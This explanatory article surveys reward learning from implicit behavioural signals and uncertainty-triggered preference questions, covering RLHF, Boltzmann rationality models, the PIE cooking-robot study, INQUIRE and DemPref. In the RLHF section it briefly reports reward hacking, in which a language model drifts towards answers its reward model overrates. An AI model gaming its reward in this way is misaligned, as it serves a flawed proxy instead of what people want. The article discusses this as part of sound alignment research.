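# Combining implicit behavioural signals with uncertainty-triggered questions in reward learning

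## Reward models, implicit signals and the decision to ask

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which an AI system learns its objective from human behaviour and judgements. Many objectives are hard to write down, as conventional programming would require. Nobody has a formula for a properly cleaned table or a helpful answer, although most people recognise one when they see it. The learner therefore fits a reward model, a function whose score for a behaviour predicts how much a person will want it. It then trains a policy, the system's rule for choosing what to do, to earn high scores.

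A reward model can learn from people's answers to questions, such as which of two replies they prefer, and from their unprompted behaviour, such as where they look, what they click, how they carry out a task and how long they hesitate. Answers are clearer but take time to give, while behaviour is harder to interpret but requires no extra effort from people. A learner that uses both can train mostly on behaviour and ask someone a question only when it remains uncertain.

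### Training from comparisons

The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error against a numerical reward, and RLHF learns that reward from people's feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes three processes that run in parallel. In the first, the policy acts in Atari games or simulated robot tasks, and a standard algorithm adjusts it towards higher predicted reward. In the second, a person sees pairs of one- to two-second clips of that behaviour and, for each pair, picks the better clip, calls a tie or declines to compare. The third repeatedly refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far.

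The contractors took three to five seconds to judge an average pair and spent between half an hour and five hours on a task. They saw less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. About an hour of comparisons was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour for which the researchers had no obvious formula.

Language-model training follows the same pattern, with two answers to one prompt in place of two clips. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes the standard pipeline, in which developers first fit the reward model to a dataset of comparisons and then train the language model against it. The language model can then drift towards answers that the reward model overrates, a failure known as reward hacking. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons of the policy's current behaviour during training helped to prevent this.

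A comparison yields a choice and no number, so the learner needs a rule that connects choices to scores. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores that the reward model gives the two options. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, so the predicted chance that the person picks A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result, because only the difference matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

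The learner fits the model by adjusting the scores to make people's observed choices more probable. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the observed choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B, so a surprising answer moves the scores more. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps any prediction at 95%. They reasoned that raters make mistakes at a fairly constant rate, even when one clip is plainly better.

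### Behaviour as a choice

The same mathematics can cover behaviour that nobody offered as an answer. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat any human behaviour as a choice from a set of options, whether or not anyone laid the options out. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen stopping over letting it carry on. Someone who lines up the shoes by the door has spent effort on one state of the hallway when others were available. The learner maps each option to a course of robot behaviour, so that the reward function can score it, and then applies the Boltzmann model:

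P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / (sum of exp(β · r(c′)) over every option c′)

The probability of an option thus rises exponentially with its reward. The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably a person's behaviour follows their preferences. With two options and β equal to 1, the formula is the same as Bradley–Terry. If one option's reward is one point higher than the other's, a person picks it 50% of the time when β is 0, 73% when β is 1 and 95% when β is 3. A person with infinite β never chooses the worse option.

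The learner then updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule after each observed choice. Suppose a robot considers it equally likely that carrying on is harmful (two points worse than stopping) or useful (one point better), and a person presses the off switch. At β = 1, the probability of that press is 0.88 if carrying on is harmful and 0.27 if it is useful, so the robot's belief in harm rises from 50% to 77%. At β = 3, the same press raises it to 95%.

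One button press can therefore count as weak or near-conclusive evidence, depending on the value of β the designer chooses. Much earlier work set β to 1 for every kind of feedback. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested this default in simulated grid worlds and with real users. Setting β too high seriously harmed learning because the learner treated people's mistakes as strong evidence, while setting it too low did much less harm. They recommend fitting β separately for each type of feedback, and got good estimates from a short calibration phase in which people gave feedback on a goal already given to the learner.

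The coefficient is still commonly used. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it in the form above, while *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses a separate β for each feature of the robot's behaviour in each question, to represent what the person is attending to.

A weakness of this approach, which Jeon and colleagues acknowledge, is that the learner never observes an implicit set of options and may guess it wrongly. If the person did not know where the off switch was, leaving the robot running is not evidence that they approved of its behaviour.

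### Implicit signals and explicit feedback

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest classification of human feedback. It surveys 141 papers and sorts feedback along nine dimensions, such as whether it evaluates or instructs, whether the person volunteers it or responds to a query, and whether it concerns one option or compares several. It adds seven measures of feedback quality, including effort, dependence on context and precision. One of the nine dimensions, expression form, separates explicit from implicit feedback. A reward model can use a button press or a rating more or less directly, but a gesture or a change in brain activity first needs a statistical model to translate it.

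By that test deliberate gestures and ordinary speech also count as implicit. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, draw the line at intent, and their examples include scowling at a robot vacuum cleaner. Intent is the more useful line for deciding when to ask, since it separates evidence that arrives anyway from evidence that someone has to stop and give. Explicit feedback is then a judgement that a person gives on purpose. An implicit signal is behaviour that carries information about preferences but that the person did not mean as feedback. (Jeon and colleagues use "implicit" for the set of options, so a deliberate demonstration is for them an implicit choice.)

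Implicit signals are much more plentiful than explicit ratings. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analysed nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant at Google, covering 372 developers and about 36,000 conversation turns. Developers pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6% of turns. A language model that classified the tone of their follow-up messages detected a positive or negative signal in about 8%.

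Those signals are numerous but imperfect. The automatic labels matched human labels in 75% of a checked sample. Even a perfect label would record only how the developer felt, which Nam and colleagues distinguish from whether the code was right. Explicit judgements have errors too. Metz and colleagues expect comparisons between observed options to be the most consistent kind of feedback because comparisons give people few ways to vary their responses, but they inferred this from the structure of the task and did not measure it.

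In the same taxonomy, the order is reversed for effort, with implicit feedback taking little or no conscious effort and demonstrations and written descriptions taking the most. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) noted that direct requests for feedback can disrupt users, so they looked for feedback already present in two large collections of chat logs. Training on the content of that feedback helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

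The hardest problem with implicit signals is ambiguity. A smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. It may also come before the event it relates to or after a delay, so the learner has to guess what caused it. Cui and colleagues tested how well humans could infer rewards from such reactions. Six of the researchers watched recordings of 17 people reacting to a simulated taxi, with the meaning of the game's objects hidden, and tried to rank three types of object by reward. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they averaged 0.21, and only one of the six did significantly better than chance. That person scored 0.57, which suggests that the reactions did contain information about the rewards.

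Clicks are ambiguous in a different way. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats an observed copy as preference times action, meaning that a user copies an answer only if they like it and are also in a position to copy something. The log therefore holds no definite negatives, because an uncopied answer may be a bad one, or a good one that the user read but had no reason to paste anywhere.

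Copying data also has selection bias, since users copy some kinds of answer more than others. Suppose users like 80% of both factual and conversational answers, but copy 50% of the factual answers they like and only 5% of the conversational ones. They will then copy 40% of all factual answers and 4% of all conversational ones. A reward model that treats every uncopied answer as disliked will rate factual answers far too highly relative to conversational ones, and more data will not correct this. Wang and colleagues propose a correction that estimates the probability of each explanation for a missing copy. It removes the bias if those estimates are right. They tested it by simulating copying on datasets of explicit ratings.

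The case for combining the two kinds of evidence is that each is strong roughly where the other is weak. Yet in a survey of work up to 2024, Metz and colleagues found the combination of explicit and implicit feedback "still relatively rare". Work on mixing feedback types more generally has continued since. *MAVRL* (2026) learns one reward function from several types of feedback and reports its best overall performance when using all of them. The gain remained when the total number of samples was held fixed, so it did not come only from having more data.

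### What a question can and cannot resolve

A reward model's predictions may be uncertain because it has too little data or because people's answers vary. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) give the standard definitions in *probly*, a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the learner's lack of knowledge. Aleatoric uncertainty, or noise, comes from randomness in the process that generates the data, and would remain even if the true probabilities were known.

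The same prediction can reflect either randomness in a person's choices or the learner's lack of knowledge. Suppose a reward model gives a 50% chance that someone prefers answer A to answer B. The person may have no settled preference and pick A half the time, in which case asking again would do little more than confirm the estimate. Or the learner may never have seen answers like these. Copies of the reward model trained on different samples of the data might then disagree sharply, with some putting A's chance at 95% and others at 5%, and still average about 50%. A single reply would be very informative in this second case, so epistemic uncertainty is the proper reason to ask.

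When most of the uncertainty comes from noise, *JUCAL* (2026) suggests measuring more about each case instead of collecting more labels. For preferences, that could mean recording the person's circumstances or how long they hesitated.

Most reward models cannot make the distinction. They return one score per answer and, as *RewardUQ* points out, ignore the epistemic uncertainty that results from limited feedback. Ensembles of reward models are the most common way to estimate this uncertainty.

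The practical value of separating epistemic uncertainty from noise depends on how well the epistemic part is estimated. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) used an image-recognition task built so that the exact epistemic uncertainty was available. Choosing which images to label by that quantity gave a 1.6 times larger accuracy gain than choosing by total uncertainty, and needed 47.8% fewer labels to reach the same mid-range performance. Hofman and colleagues had to estimate the uncertainty, as any real system must. They found that total uncertainty, which includes noise, worked at least as well as the epistemic part on image data and clearly better on tabular data, where most methods failed to beat random selection. They suspect this is because noise is high near the boundary between categories, where labels are useful.

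Both studies concern classification. In reward learning, Christiano and colleagues chose the pairs on which their ensemble disagreed most, and in some tasks this led to worse performance than choosing pairs at random. Selecting questions by epistemic uncertainty is still sound in principle, but a poor estimate of that uncertainty can waste questions.

### The full loop

With these parts in place, a learner that watches and sometimes asks works as follows:

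1. The policy acts, and the system records what the person does: their own actions, clicks, gaze or pauses.
2. The learner updates the reward model, shifting belief towards reward functions under which that behaviour would have been probable.
3. It measures the epistemic uncertainty that remains, for example how far the members of an ensemble disagree about which of two options is better.
4. If the uncertainty passes a threshold and the feedback budget (the limit on questions or human time) allows, the learner sends a preference query. Otherwise it continues without one.
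5. If an answer comes back, the learner updates the reward model again, now with an explicit comparison.
6. Reinforcement learning trains the policy against the new reward model, and the policy's changed behaviour starts the next round.

The 2017 system used no implicit signals. Its uncertainty estimate determined which pair to show, but not whether to show one. Each of its main robotics runs used 700 human comparisons.

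The designer must still decide how to weigh the signals, what triggers a question and how much burden to assign to each question. The weights are usually set through β, within a single likelihood that covers both kinds of evidence. They matter more here than in ordinary reward learning because they also affect when the learner asks. If β for clicks is too high, thousands of clicks will outweigh a handful of careful answers, and the learner's uncertainty will shrink faster than the evidence justifies. Selection bias has the same effect but is harder to notice, and in either case a learner that becomes sure of a wrong conclusion stops asking the questions that would expose it.

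The simplest rule for when to ask is a threshold on uncertainty. *Asking Smarter Questions* instead picks the query whose answer is expected to give the learner the most information about the reward, measured as mutual information. This ranks the possible questions, but the designer must still decide when even the best one is not worth asking. The ranking depends on β. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when people act erratically, and less informative when they act reliably.

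Prompting people for feedback takes their time and can also make their answers less informative. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026), 44 people sorted crates beside a robot in virtual reality and judged whether it kept its distance. Some saw a prompt after every third crate, while the others opened the feedback window when they chose. The prompted group gave more answers, 9.2 per person against 5.2, with no credible difference in mental workload. But 93% of the prompted answers were positive, against 78% of the volunteered ones, and the volunteered answers matched how safe people said they had felt much more closely. The prompt appeared just as a delivery finished, which may have encouraged positive answers, and a fixed schedule is a cruder rule than an uncertainty trigger. Even so, a question timed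 to suit the learner may come when the person has nothing useful to report.

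## A cooking robot that learns from actions and button presses

A robot that works beside someone can gather evidence about their preferences from what they do. *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called PIE, short for preference learning from implicit and explicit feedback. A person and a robot arm make pizzas together, with the robot fetching ingredients and the person assembling them. The robot treats everything the person does in the task as an implicit signal. The person can also press one of two buttons to rate the robot's last action as good or bad, and both kinds of feedback train one reward model. PIE has no uncertainty trigger, because the robot never decides to ask anything, but it shows how the two kinds of feedback can be combined and how much depends on the weight given to each.

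The Yale University group behind PIE had already found problems with using nonverbal reactions or button presses alone. In *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences* (2023), Candon, Chen and colleagues filmed 194 people playing the video game Space Invaders with a computer-controlled partner, and used their reactions to help predict which of two partner behaviours they preferred. The reactions were informative, but it was hard to tell what had caused them. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon describes a player who suddenly looked confused and upset. This could have been mistaken for a reaction to the partner, but the player had just lost a life for the first time. When people played the same game beside a small humanoid robot, they gave it little feedback through buttons because they were busy playing. Task actions partly avoid both problems,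 since people produce them even when busy and they are easier to interpret than facial expressions.

### One set of weights for two cooks

PIE gives the robot and the person a reward each, and splits both into a goal part and a preference part:

R_robot = G_robot + γ · (w · φ_robot)

R_human = G_human + γ · (w · φ_human)

G rewards progress towards the ordered pizza, which both partners know. The features φ describe how an action relates to things the person might care about, the weights w are how much the person cares about each, and γ sets the importance of these preferences relative to the goal. Six of the eight weights concern the order of ingredients, such as cheese before sauce, and two concern how many ingredients may be on the shared worktop at once. The robot also knows the features but has to learn w.

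The robot can learn from watching the person because the same w appears in both lines. It cannot simply copy the person, because its job is to fetch ingredients such as pepperoni from storage, while the person puts them on the pizza. But if the person adds cheese before sauce when both are within reach, the weight on that order rises, and the robot then has a reason to fetch the cheese first.

Shared weights are also a strong assumption. Candon told AIhub that she loves to cook and would want a robot to do little more than wash her dishes, whereas someone who hates cooking might want it to do everything. Her enthusiasm for cooking would be poor evidence that the robot should cook too. The pizza task avoids this problem because it has fixed roles and a short list of possible preferences, but a household robot would soon encounter it.

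### Accepted and rejected actions

PIE stores each piece of feedback as two sets of actions, one accepted and one rejected:

| Event | Accepted set | Rejected set |
|---|---|---|
| The person acts | The action they took | Every other action open to them |
| The person presses "good" | The robot's action | Every other action open to the robot |
| The person presses "bad" | Every other action open to the robot | The robot's action |

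The probability of a record, given some candidate weights, is then

P(record) = (sum of exp(β · R(a)) over the accepted actions) / (sum of exp(β · R(a)) over all accepted and rejected actions)

This is the Boltzmann model again, extended to sets. For the person's own actions, R is R_human and the rationality coefficient is β_imp. For button presses, R is R_robot and the coefficient is β_exp. The joint likelihood L(w) is the product of these probabilities over all records so far from both channels. The robot looks for the weights that maximize L(w). It starts with a collection of random candidate weight vectors, adjusts each one after every new piece of feedback to raise the logarithm of L(w), and uses their average as its estimate.

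Suppose β_exp is 1 and the robot can take three actions, which one candidate set of weights gives rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these rewards are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and their sum is 11.11. If the robot takes the first action, these weights predict a "good" press with probability 7.39 / 11.11, or 67%, and a "bad" press with probability 33%. A "bad" press is therefore evidence against these weights and for others that rank the action lower.

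The two buttons provide different amounts of information. If the robot has ten possible actions and they all score equally under the current weights, the formula gives a "good" press a probability of 10% and a "bad" press 90%, so the "good" press moves the weights much further. The formula treats it as a choice of that action over all nine others, although the person may have meant only that the action was acceptable. Jeon and colleagues interpret praise and punishment differently. They treat punishment as a preference for the behaviour the person had expected, citing experiments in which people judged a robot against their expectations of it. On that account, the meaning of the same press can change during a session as the robot improves and the person expects more.

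The robot learns from an action only if the person had an alternative, which depends partly on what the robot has already fetched. If only one action is available, the fraction equals 1 whatever the weights are. PIE also evaluates each action by its immediate reward. Candon and colleagues consider this reasonable for large steps such as adding an ingredient, but a task whose reward comes late would need a model of people who plan ahead.

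### Simulated cooks and real ones

Candon and colleagues first simulated 100 interactions of ten pizzas each, drawing new preferences at random for each interaction. The simulated person chose actions by the Boltzmann model. At every step they also pressed a button, always correctly choosing "good" if no available action would have scored higher and "bad" otherwise. After ten pizzas, the distance between the estimated and true weights averaged 0.15 when the robot used both channels, 0.25 with explicit feedback only and 0.24 with implicit feedback only. The advantage over either channel alone was statistically significant.

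Those averages cover three levels of rationality, with β at 0.1, 1 or 10. The robot had the correct β for the person's actions and used the same value for the button presses. When β was 1 or 10, the error from combining both signals was 0.08 or 0.09. The highest error, 0.44, came from buttons alone at a β of 0.1, because the robot treated the presses as nearly random even though they were perfect.

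In a second experiment, the simulated person acted with a β of 1 or 10, and the robot set β_imp to either the correct value or the other one. The wrong value usually raised the error, especially when the person was erratic and the robot assumed they were reliable. The error was significantly higher with the wrong β_imp than with the right one, even when the robot used the more suitable of two values for β_exp, the coefficient for the buttons. The choice of β_exp mattered less, with average errors of 0.10 and 0.12.

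The simulation is a favourable test because the simulated person chose actions by the same model the robot used to interpret them and pressed a button at every step. Real people do neither, so Candon and colleagues recruited 21 participants, most of them students, for sessions of about 45 minutes with a robot arm. Each participant made a practice pizza, which the researchers used to fit both coefficients to that person, and then three more while following a preference they had picked from a list. A small tabletop robot occasionally reminded them that they could give feedback. The robot arm did not improve during the session, because all the learning was done afterwards on the recorded data.

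| | Both channels | Explicit only | Implicit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: weight error | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 21 people: weight error | 0.849 | 1.005 | 0.911 |
| 21 people: action conflicts | 0.364 | 0.466 | 0.333 |

After three pizzas instead of ten, and with far fewer button presses, the weight errors were much larger than in simulation. The combination again had the lowest error, but the overall effect of feedback type was not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.07). Error with buttons alone was significantly above the overall average (p = 0.037). The researchers did not test the conditions against one another and advise interpreting the results with caution.

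The last row gives the share of actions in which a robot following the learned weights would not make the best choice. Implicit signals alone did slightly better than the combination, but the gap of 0.031 is only about half the standard error of either figure, so it isn't evidence that the buttons did harm. The study therefore offers some support for adding actions to buttons, but very little for the reverse. Even in the best condition, the robot would have chosen wrongly about a third of the time.

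The procedure may also have made people's actions more informative than they would be at home. Participants had just chosen a preference, and an experimenter had talked them through hypothetical situations to make sure they understood it. By contrast, someone cooking dinner at home may put the sauce on first only because the jar is closer.

### What happened to the questions

PIE takes its accepted and rejected sets from *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022), which does ask questions. Its robot learner can request four kinds of explicit feedback: a demonstration, a choice between two behaviours, a correction to one behaviour, or a good-or-bad judgement. Before each question, it simulates the possible answers under its current candidate weights and picks the question whose answer it predicts will narrow those candidates most. It can also discount each kind of feedback by the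 burden it places on the person.

In three simulated tasks that did not account for the user's effort, INQUIRE first asked for a demonstration and then mostly for comparisons. In a fourth, where it estimated the weights directly and demonstrations were unavailable, it asked for corrections in the first 14 to 18 questions, then switched to comparisons. Its advantage was clearest when every question had to start from the same situation. A second demonstration from the same starting point is likely to resemble the first, so a learner limited to demonstrations soon stops improving.

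INQUIRE always asks something, because it has no rule for deciding whether to ask, only what to ask. It also has no implicit signals to learn from between questions. It used a single β of 20 for all four kinds of feedback, and Fitzgerald and colleagues tested it only with a simulated teacher who answered as well as possible. They suggest separate β values as future work, because a person's mistakes in a demonstration differ from a mistaken button press. Using separate values could change which questions the system selects.

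A robot could learn from a stream of actions, as PIE does, and choose its questions as INQUIRE does. Other robots already use earlier behaviour to choose what to ask. Disagreement among PIE's candidate weights could trigger the questions, but it is a doubtful measure of uncertainty because each update moves every candidate towards weights that fit the same data. The candidates can therefore come to agree on a preference even when there is very little evidence for it.

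*Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users*, Candon's (2026) dissertation, leaves open how a robot should account for its confidence in different signals and what it should do when they conflict. It also leaves open whether the robot could use its gaze or a pointing gesture to invite feedback when it is uncertain. In the earlier interview, Candon suggested that the robot could also ask for a judgement just after the person has visibly reacted to something.

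### How implicit signals can silence the trigger

An invented example shows what can go wrong once a trigger is added. A robot starts with a 50% probability on each of two hypotheses, that a person wants the sauce on first or that they want the cheese on first. It asks questions until one hypothesis reaches 90%. The person's answers are correct 90% of the time. The robot also observes which jar the person reaches for first, an implicit signal that matches their true preference 55% of the time.

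One answer multiplies the odds of the hypothesis it supports by 0.9 / 0.1, or 9, which raises the robot's confidence in that hypothesis from 50% to 90%. One implicit signal multiplies the odds by 0.55 / 0.45, or about 1.22. Since 1.22^11 is about 9, an answer shifts the odds about as much as having 11 more signals for one hypothesis than for the other. Signals this weak often contradict each other. If they are independent, the robot would have to observe about 88 on average before one hypothesis led by 11.

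Now suppose the robot assumes that the implicit signals are right 80% of the time. Each signal then multiplies the odds by 4. Two that agree bring the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%, and the robot has no reason to ask. The correct probability is 60%.

| First two signals | How often | The robot's belief | Does it ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 30% | 94% for the true preference | No |
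| Both wrong | 20% | 94% for the false preference | No |
| One of each | 50% | 50% for each | Yes |

If the robot asks one question whenever the signals split, it ends up wrong in about 25% of cases. If it ignored the jars and always asked one question, it would be wrong in 10%. Using the jars halves the number of questions but leads to two and a half times as many errors, and the robot still calculates that it is at least 90% sure every time. Misweighted implicit data can thus keep the trigger from firing in exactly the cases where a question would have helped. Later signals may correct the mistake, since slightly more than half of them point the right way, but the robot can act on the wrong preference for a long time first.

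If the two options differ by one point of reward, 55% reliability corresponds to a β of 0.2 and 80% to a β of 1.39, so the robot's coefficient is about seven times too high. This error is smaller than the tenfold error Candon and colleagues tested. Even the common default β of 1 implies 73% reliability, and three agreeing signals would then raise the robot's confidence to 95%.

Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that, for the same observed behaviour, a higher assumed β concentrates the learner's belief on fewer reward functions, whether or not the behaviour reflected what the person wanted. If the person made a mistake, the probability of that behaviour under the true reward falls exponentially as β rises. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* notes that, in the limit of infinite β, a demonstration implies that the person prefers the demonstrated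 behaviour to every alternative. One careless movement could then rule out the true reward function.

Correlated signals make this problem worse. PIE multiplies the probabilities of all its records, as Jeon and colleagues do when they combine several kinds of behaviour. As they note, this requires the observations to be independent of each other once the reward is fixed. Behaviour in a kitchen often breaks that condition. If the cheese is closer than the sauce, the person may reach for it first on every pizza, and the records from ten pizzas will then mostly repeat the same information about where the ingredients were placed.

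In the extreme case, the second signal in the example always copies the first. The two never disagree, so the robot never asks and is wrong 45% of the time. Even if the robot knew that a single signal was 55% reliable, eleven copies of it would raise its confidence to 90%, while its chance of being right stayed at 55%. Milder correlation also matters when there are many signals. Under the usual correction for clustered data, 100 signals with a pairwise correlation of 0.1 carry about as much information as nine independent ones.

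### A separate coefficient for each channel

The reward-rational choice framework of Jeon and colleagues allows for part of the remedy. Its formula for combined evidence gives each signal its own β, so a glance, a reach and a spoken answer need not count equally, but the framework does not specify the values. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) expresses six kinds of feedback in this form, including ratings, corrections and demonstrations, and *MAVRL* sets separate rationality parameters for comparisons and demonstrations when it simulates feedback.

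Ghosal and colleagues estimate these values in their calibration phase, by choosing the β that makes a person's feedback on a known goal most probable. In their simulations, a learner calibrated on four known goals, with five pieces of feedback on each, performed about as well as one given the true β. The same method would reveal the error in the pizza example, because about 11 of twenty signals from a person with a known preference would point the right way, while the robot's model predicted 16.

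They also tested the method on seven people, who found demonstrations hard because the controls were deliberately slippery. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It was particularly helpful when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request, because β then affects both which question the learner asks and how it interprets the answer.

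Where no good estimate is available, Ghosal and colleagues advise guessing low. If a person never makes mistakes, the true reward remains a best fit to their behaviour at any β, so a cautious value loses little. For implicit signals this suits an uncertainty trigger well, since the usual cost of undervaluing them is an unnecessary question. It is less suitable for explicit answers. PIE's error of 0.44 came from undervaluing perfect button presses, and a robot that discounts a reliable answer wastes the effort the person put into giving it. (The two results are not fully comparable. Ghosal and colleagues measured how much reward the learner lost by acting on its estimate, while the PIE figure measures error in the weights, which can be large even when the robot behaves well.)

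A fitted β accounts for noise in people's behaviour better than it accounts for consistent bias. In the simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, fitting β helped with people who were short-sighted or gave too much weight to extreme moments. It did not help with people who were too optimistic about outcomes, and a value fitted to them on one goal transferred poorly to others. The badly placed jar would cause the same problem, because calibrating with a "cheese first" goal would make reaching look like an excellent signal, while calibrating with "sauce first" would make it look worthless.

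One coefficient per channel may also be too coarse. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) criticises existing methods for tying rationality to the overall scenario, since it can vary from one response to the next. The Space Invaders player's face may have been informative for most of the game but not in the second after she lost a life.

None of these methods accounts for correlation between signals, because even with perfectly fitted coefficients, the model still multiplies the signals' likelihoods as if they were independent. A designer can reduce the problem by grouping related signals, for example counting all the reaches made with one arrangement of the table as a single observation. Candon and colleagues suggest learning the preference weights and each person's coefficients together. If someone's answers kept contradicting their actions, such a system could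 lower β_imp automatically. However, it would need a steady supply of answers, which a robot that has already stopped asking questions will not get.

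## Robots that use earlier human behaviour to choose their preference questions

In the pizza example, weak evidence from behaviour stopped the robot from asking questions it needed to ask. But earlier behaviour can also help a robot choose its questions. Someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee will convey some wishes more clearly than others, and a robot that can tell which ones are unclear can ask about them.

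### Demonstrations first, questions second

In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) built a two-stage method called DemPref, which later work draws on. A person first deliberately teaches the robot by steering it through the task one or more times. These demonstrations give the robot a prior, which is a spread of plausible reward weights, before it asks any questions. The robot then shows the person pairs of possible movements and updates its estimate of the weights after each choice.

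In three simulated tasks, the robot learned as much from one demonstration and 10 questions as from 20 to 35 questions alone. In two of the tasks, three demonstrations worked better than one. They worked worse in the third, where a robot arm had to reach a target and good demonstrations were harder to produce. Extra demonstrations can hurt because DemPref, like PIE, treats them as independent evidence. If all three are slightly wrong in the same way, the prior becomes narrow around the wrong weights, and later questions have to correct the error.

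Bıyık and colleagues also proved that collecting demonstrations before questions yields at least as much information as the reverse order. A demonstration is equally informative whenever it arrives, but a robot that already has one can choose better questions. The proof assumes that the Boltzmann model correctly describes the demonstrator. In simulation, the order made a consistent but small difference.

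### Choosing a question by mutual information

DemPref can choose each question by its mutual information, which measures how much the answer is expected to reveal about the reward weights:

I(w; q | Q) = H(q | Q) − E_w[H(q | w, Q)]

Here w stands for the weights, Q for the pair of movements and q for the person's answer. H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability that is 0 bits for an answer that is certain and 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is how unpredictable the answer would be if the robot knew the weights, averaged over all the weights it considers plausible. Subtracting this noise from the first term leaves the epistemic uncertainty.

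An older method, volume removal, left out the second term and selected pairs where either answer was equally likely. Bıyık and colleagues proved that showing the same movement twice is an ideal question by that standard, although the answer reveals nothing. Mutual information scores that question zero. The researchers tested both methods with 15 people in two simulated tasks and 12 people using a real robot arm, and participants found the mutual-information questions easier to answer.

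For an example with two features, suppose a robot carrying coffee has learned that each unit of uprightness is worth 2 points to the person. It is unsure about distance from a laptop. Each unit is worth either 4 points or nothing, and the robot considers both equally likely. The Bradley–Terry model then gives these results for three possible questions:

| How movement A differs from B | Chance of choosing A if distance matters | Chance of choosing A if it does not | Mutual information |
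|---|---|---|---|
| One unit more upright | 88% | 88% | 0 bits |
| One unit farther from the laptop | 98% | 50% | 0.26 bits |
| One unit farther from the laptop, but one unit less upright | 88% | 12% | 0.47 bits |

The first question is about something the robot already knows. The second is useful, but a person who doesn't care about the laptop would have to answer at random. The third is best because the person has a clear favourite whether or not they care about the laptop. It uses the known value of uprightness to measure the unknown value of distance.

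DemPref also uses mutual information to decide when to stop asking questions. The robot subtracts a penalty for asking from each question's expected information and stops when every question's score is negative. Because further questions tend to add less information, Bıyık and colleagues proved that continuing past this point would not, on average, yield enough information to outweigh the penalties. However, DemPref collects demonstrations only once, so the person's later behaviour cannot prompt the robot to start asking again.

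The calculation also assumes that the robot can produce the movements it asks about. This may not hold for an exoskeleton, because the same setting may affect two people's effort or gait differently. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, simulated this problem and tested a rule that also gives weight to learning what each setting does to the user. The rule needed significantly fewer comparisons than mutual information to learn the simulated users' preferences. Fewer comparisons would save users time, because they have to try a new setting for each one. At the two minutes per comparison that Park and Collins assume, 200 comparisons would take nearly seven hours.

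### Finding what the teaching missed

DemPref assumes that the person paid equal attention to every feature while demonstrating. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, drop this assumption. In their example, a person guiding a robot across a cluttered table concentrates on keeping a cup upright and avoiding collisions. They also want the robot to stay away from a laptop, but they pass it at a different distance each time. To represent this, the model gives each feature its own rationality coefficient:

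P(demonstration) ∝ exp(sum of β_i · w_i · φ_i over every feature i)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", φ_i is the feature's total over the movement, and w_i is how much the person cares about it. If the product β_i · w_i is zero, the person may be indifferent to the feature (w_i is zero) or may not have been attending to it (β_i is zero). The demonstrations look the same in both cases.

To find neglected features, the robot measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations. It compares this variance with the variance among simulated demonstrators, some of whom optimised the feature and some of whom ignored it. Suppose the observed variation in distance from the laptop is four times as probable for demonstrators who ignored that distance as for those who optimised it. If neglect and attention were equally likely beforehand, there is now an 80% chance that the person neglected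 it. The robot repeats this calculation for every combination of features and chooses the most probable one.

Variance alone can't distinguish features a person has overlooked from features they don't care about, so a language model first removes those that a typical person would consider unnecessary, such as the distance to an apple on the table. People give demonstrations deliberately, but they don't intend to show what they have overlooked, so the unevenness of a demonstration is an implicit signal.

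In this first version, the robot names the neglected feature and requests more demonstrations. *Asking Smarter Questions*, by the same three researchers, replaces those with preference queries, so that people don't have to repeat something they have already struggled to do. It approximates the robot's beliefs after the demonstrations by a bell curve over the weights, then edits that curve for each type of feature:

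| Type of feature | Centre of the new prior | Width of the new prior |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant and well taught | As learned from the demonstrations | As learned from the demonstrations |
| Relevant but poorly taught | Zero | Flat, so any allowed weight is equally plausible |
| Irrelevant | Zero | Narrow |

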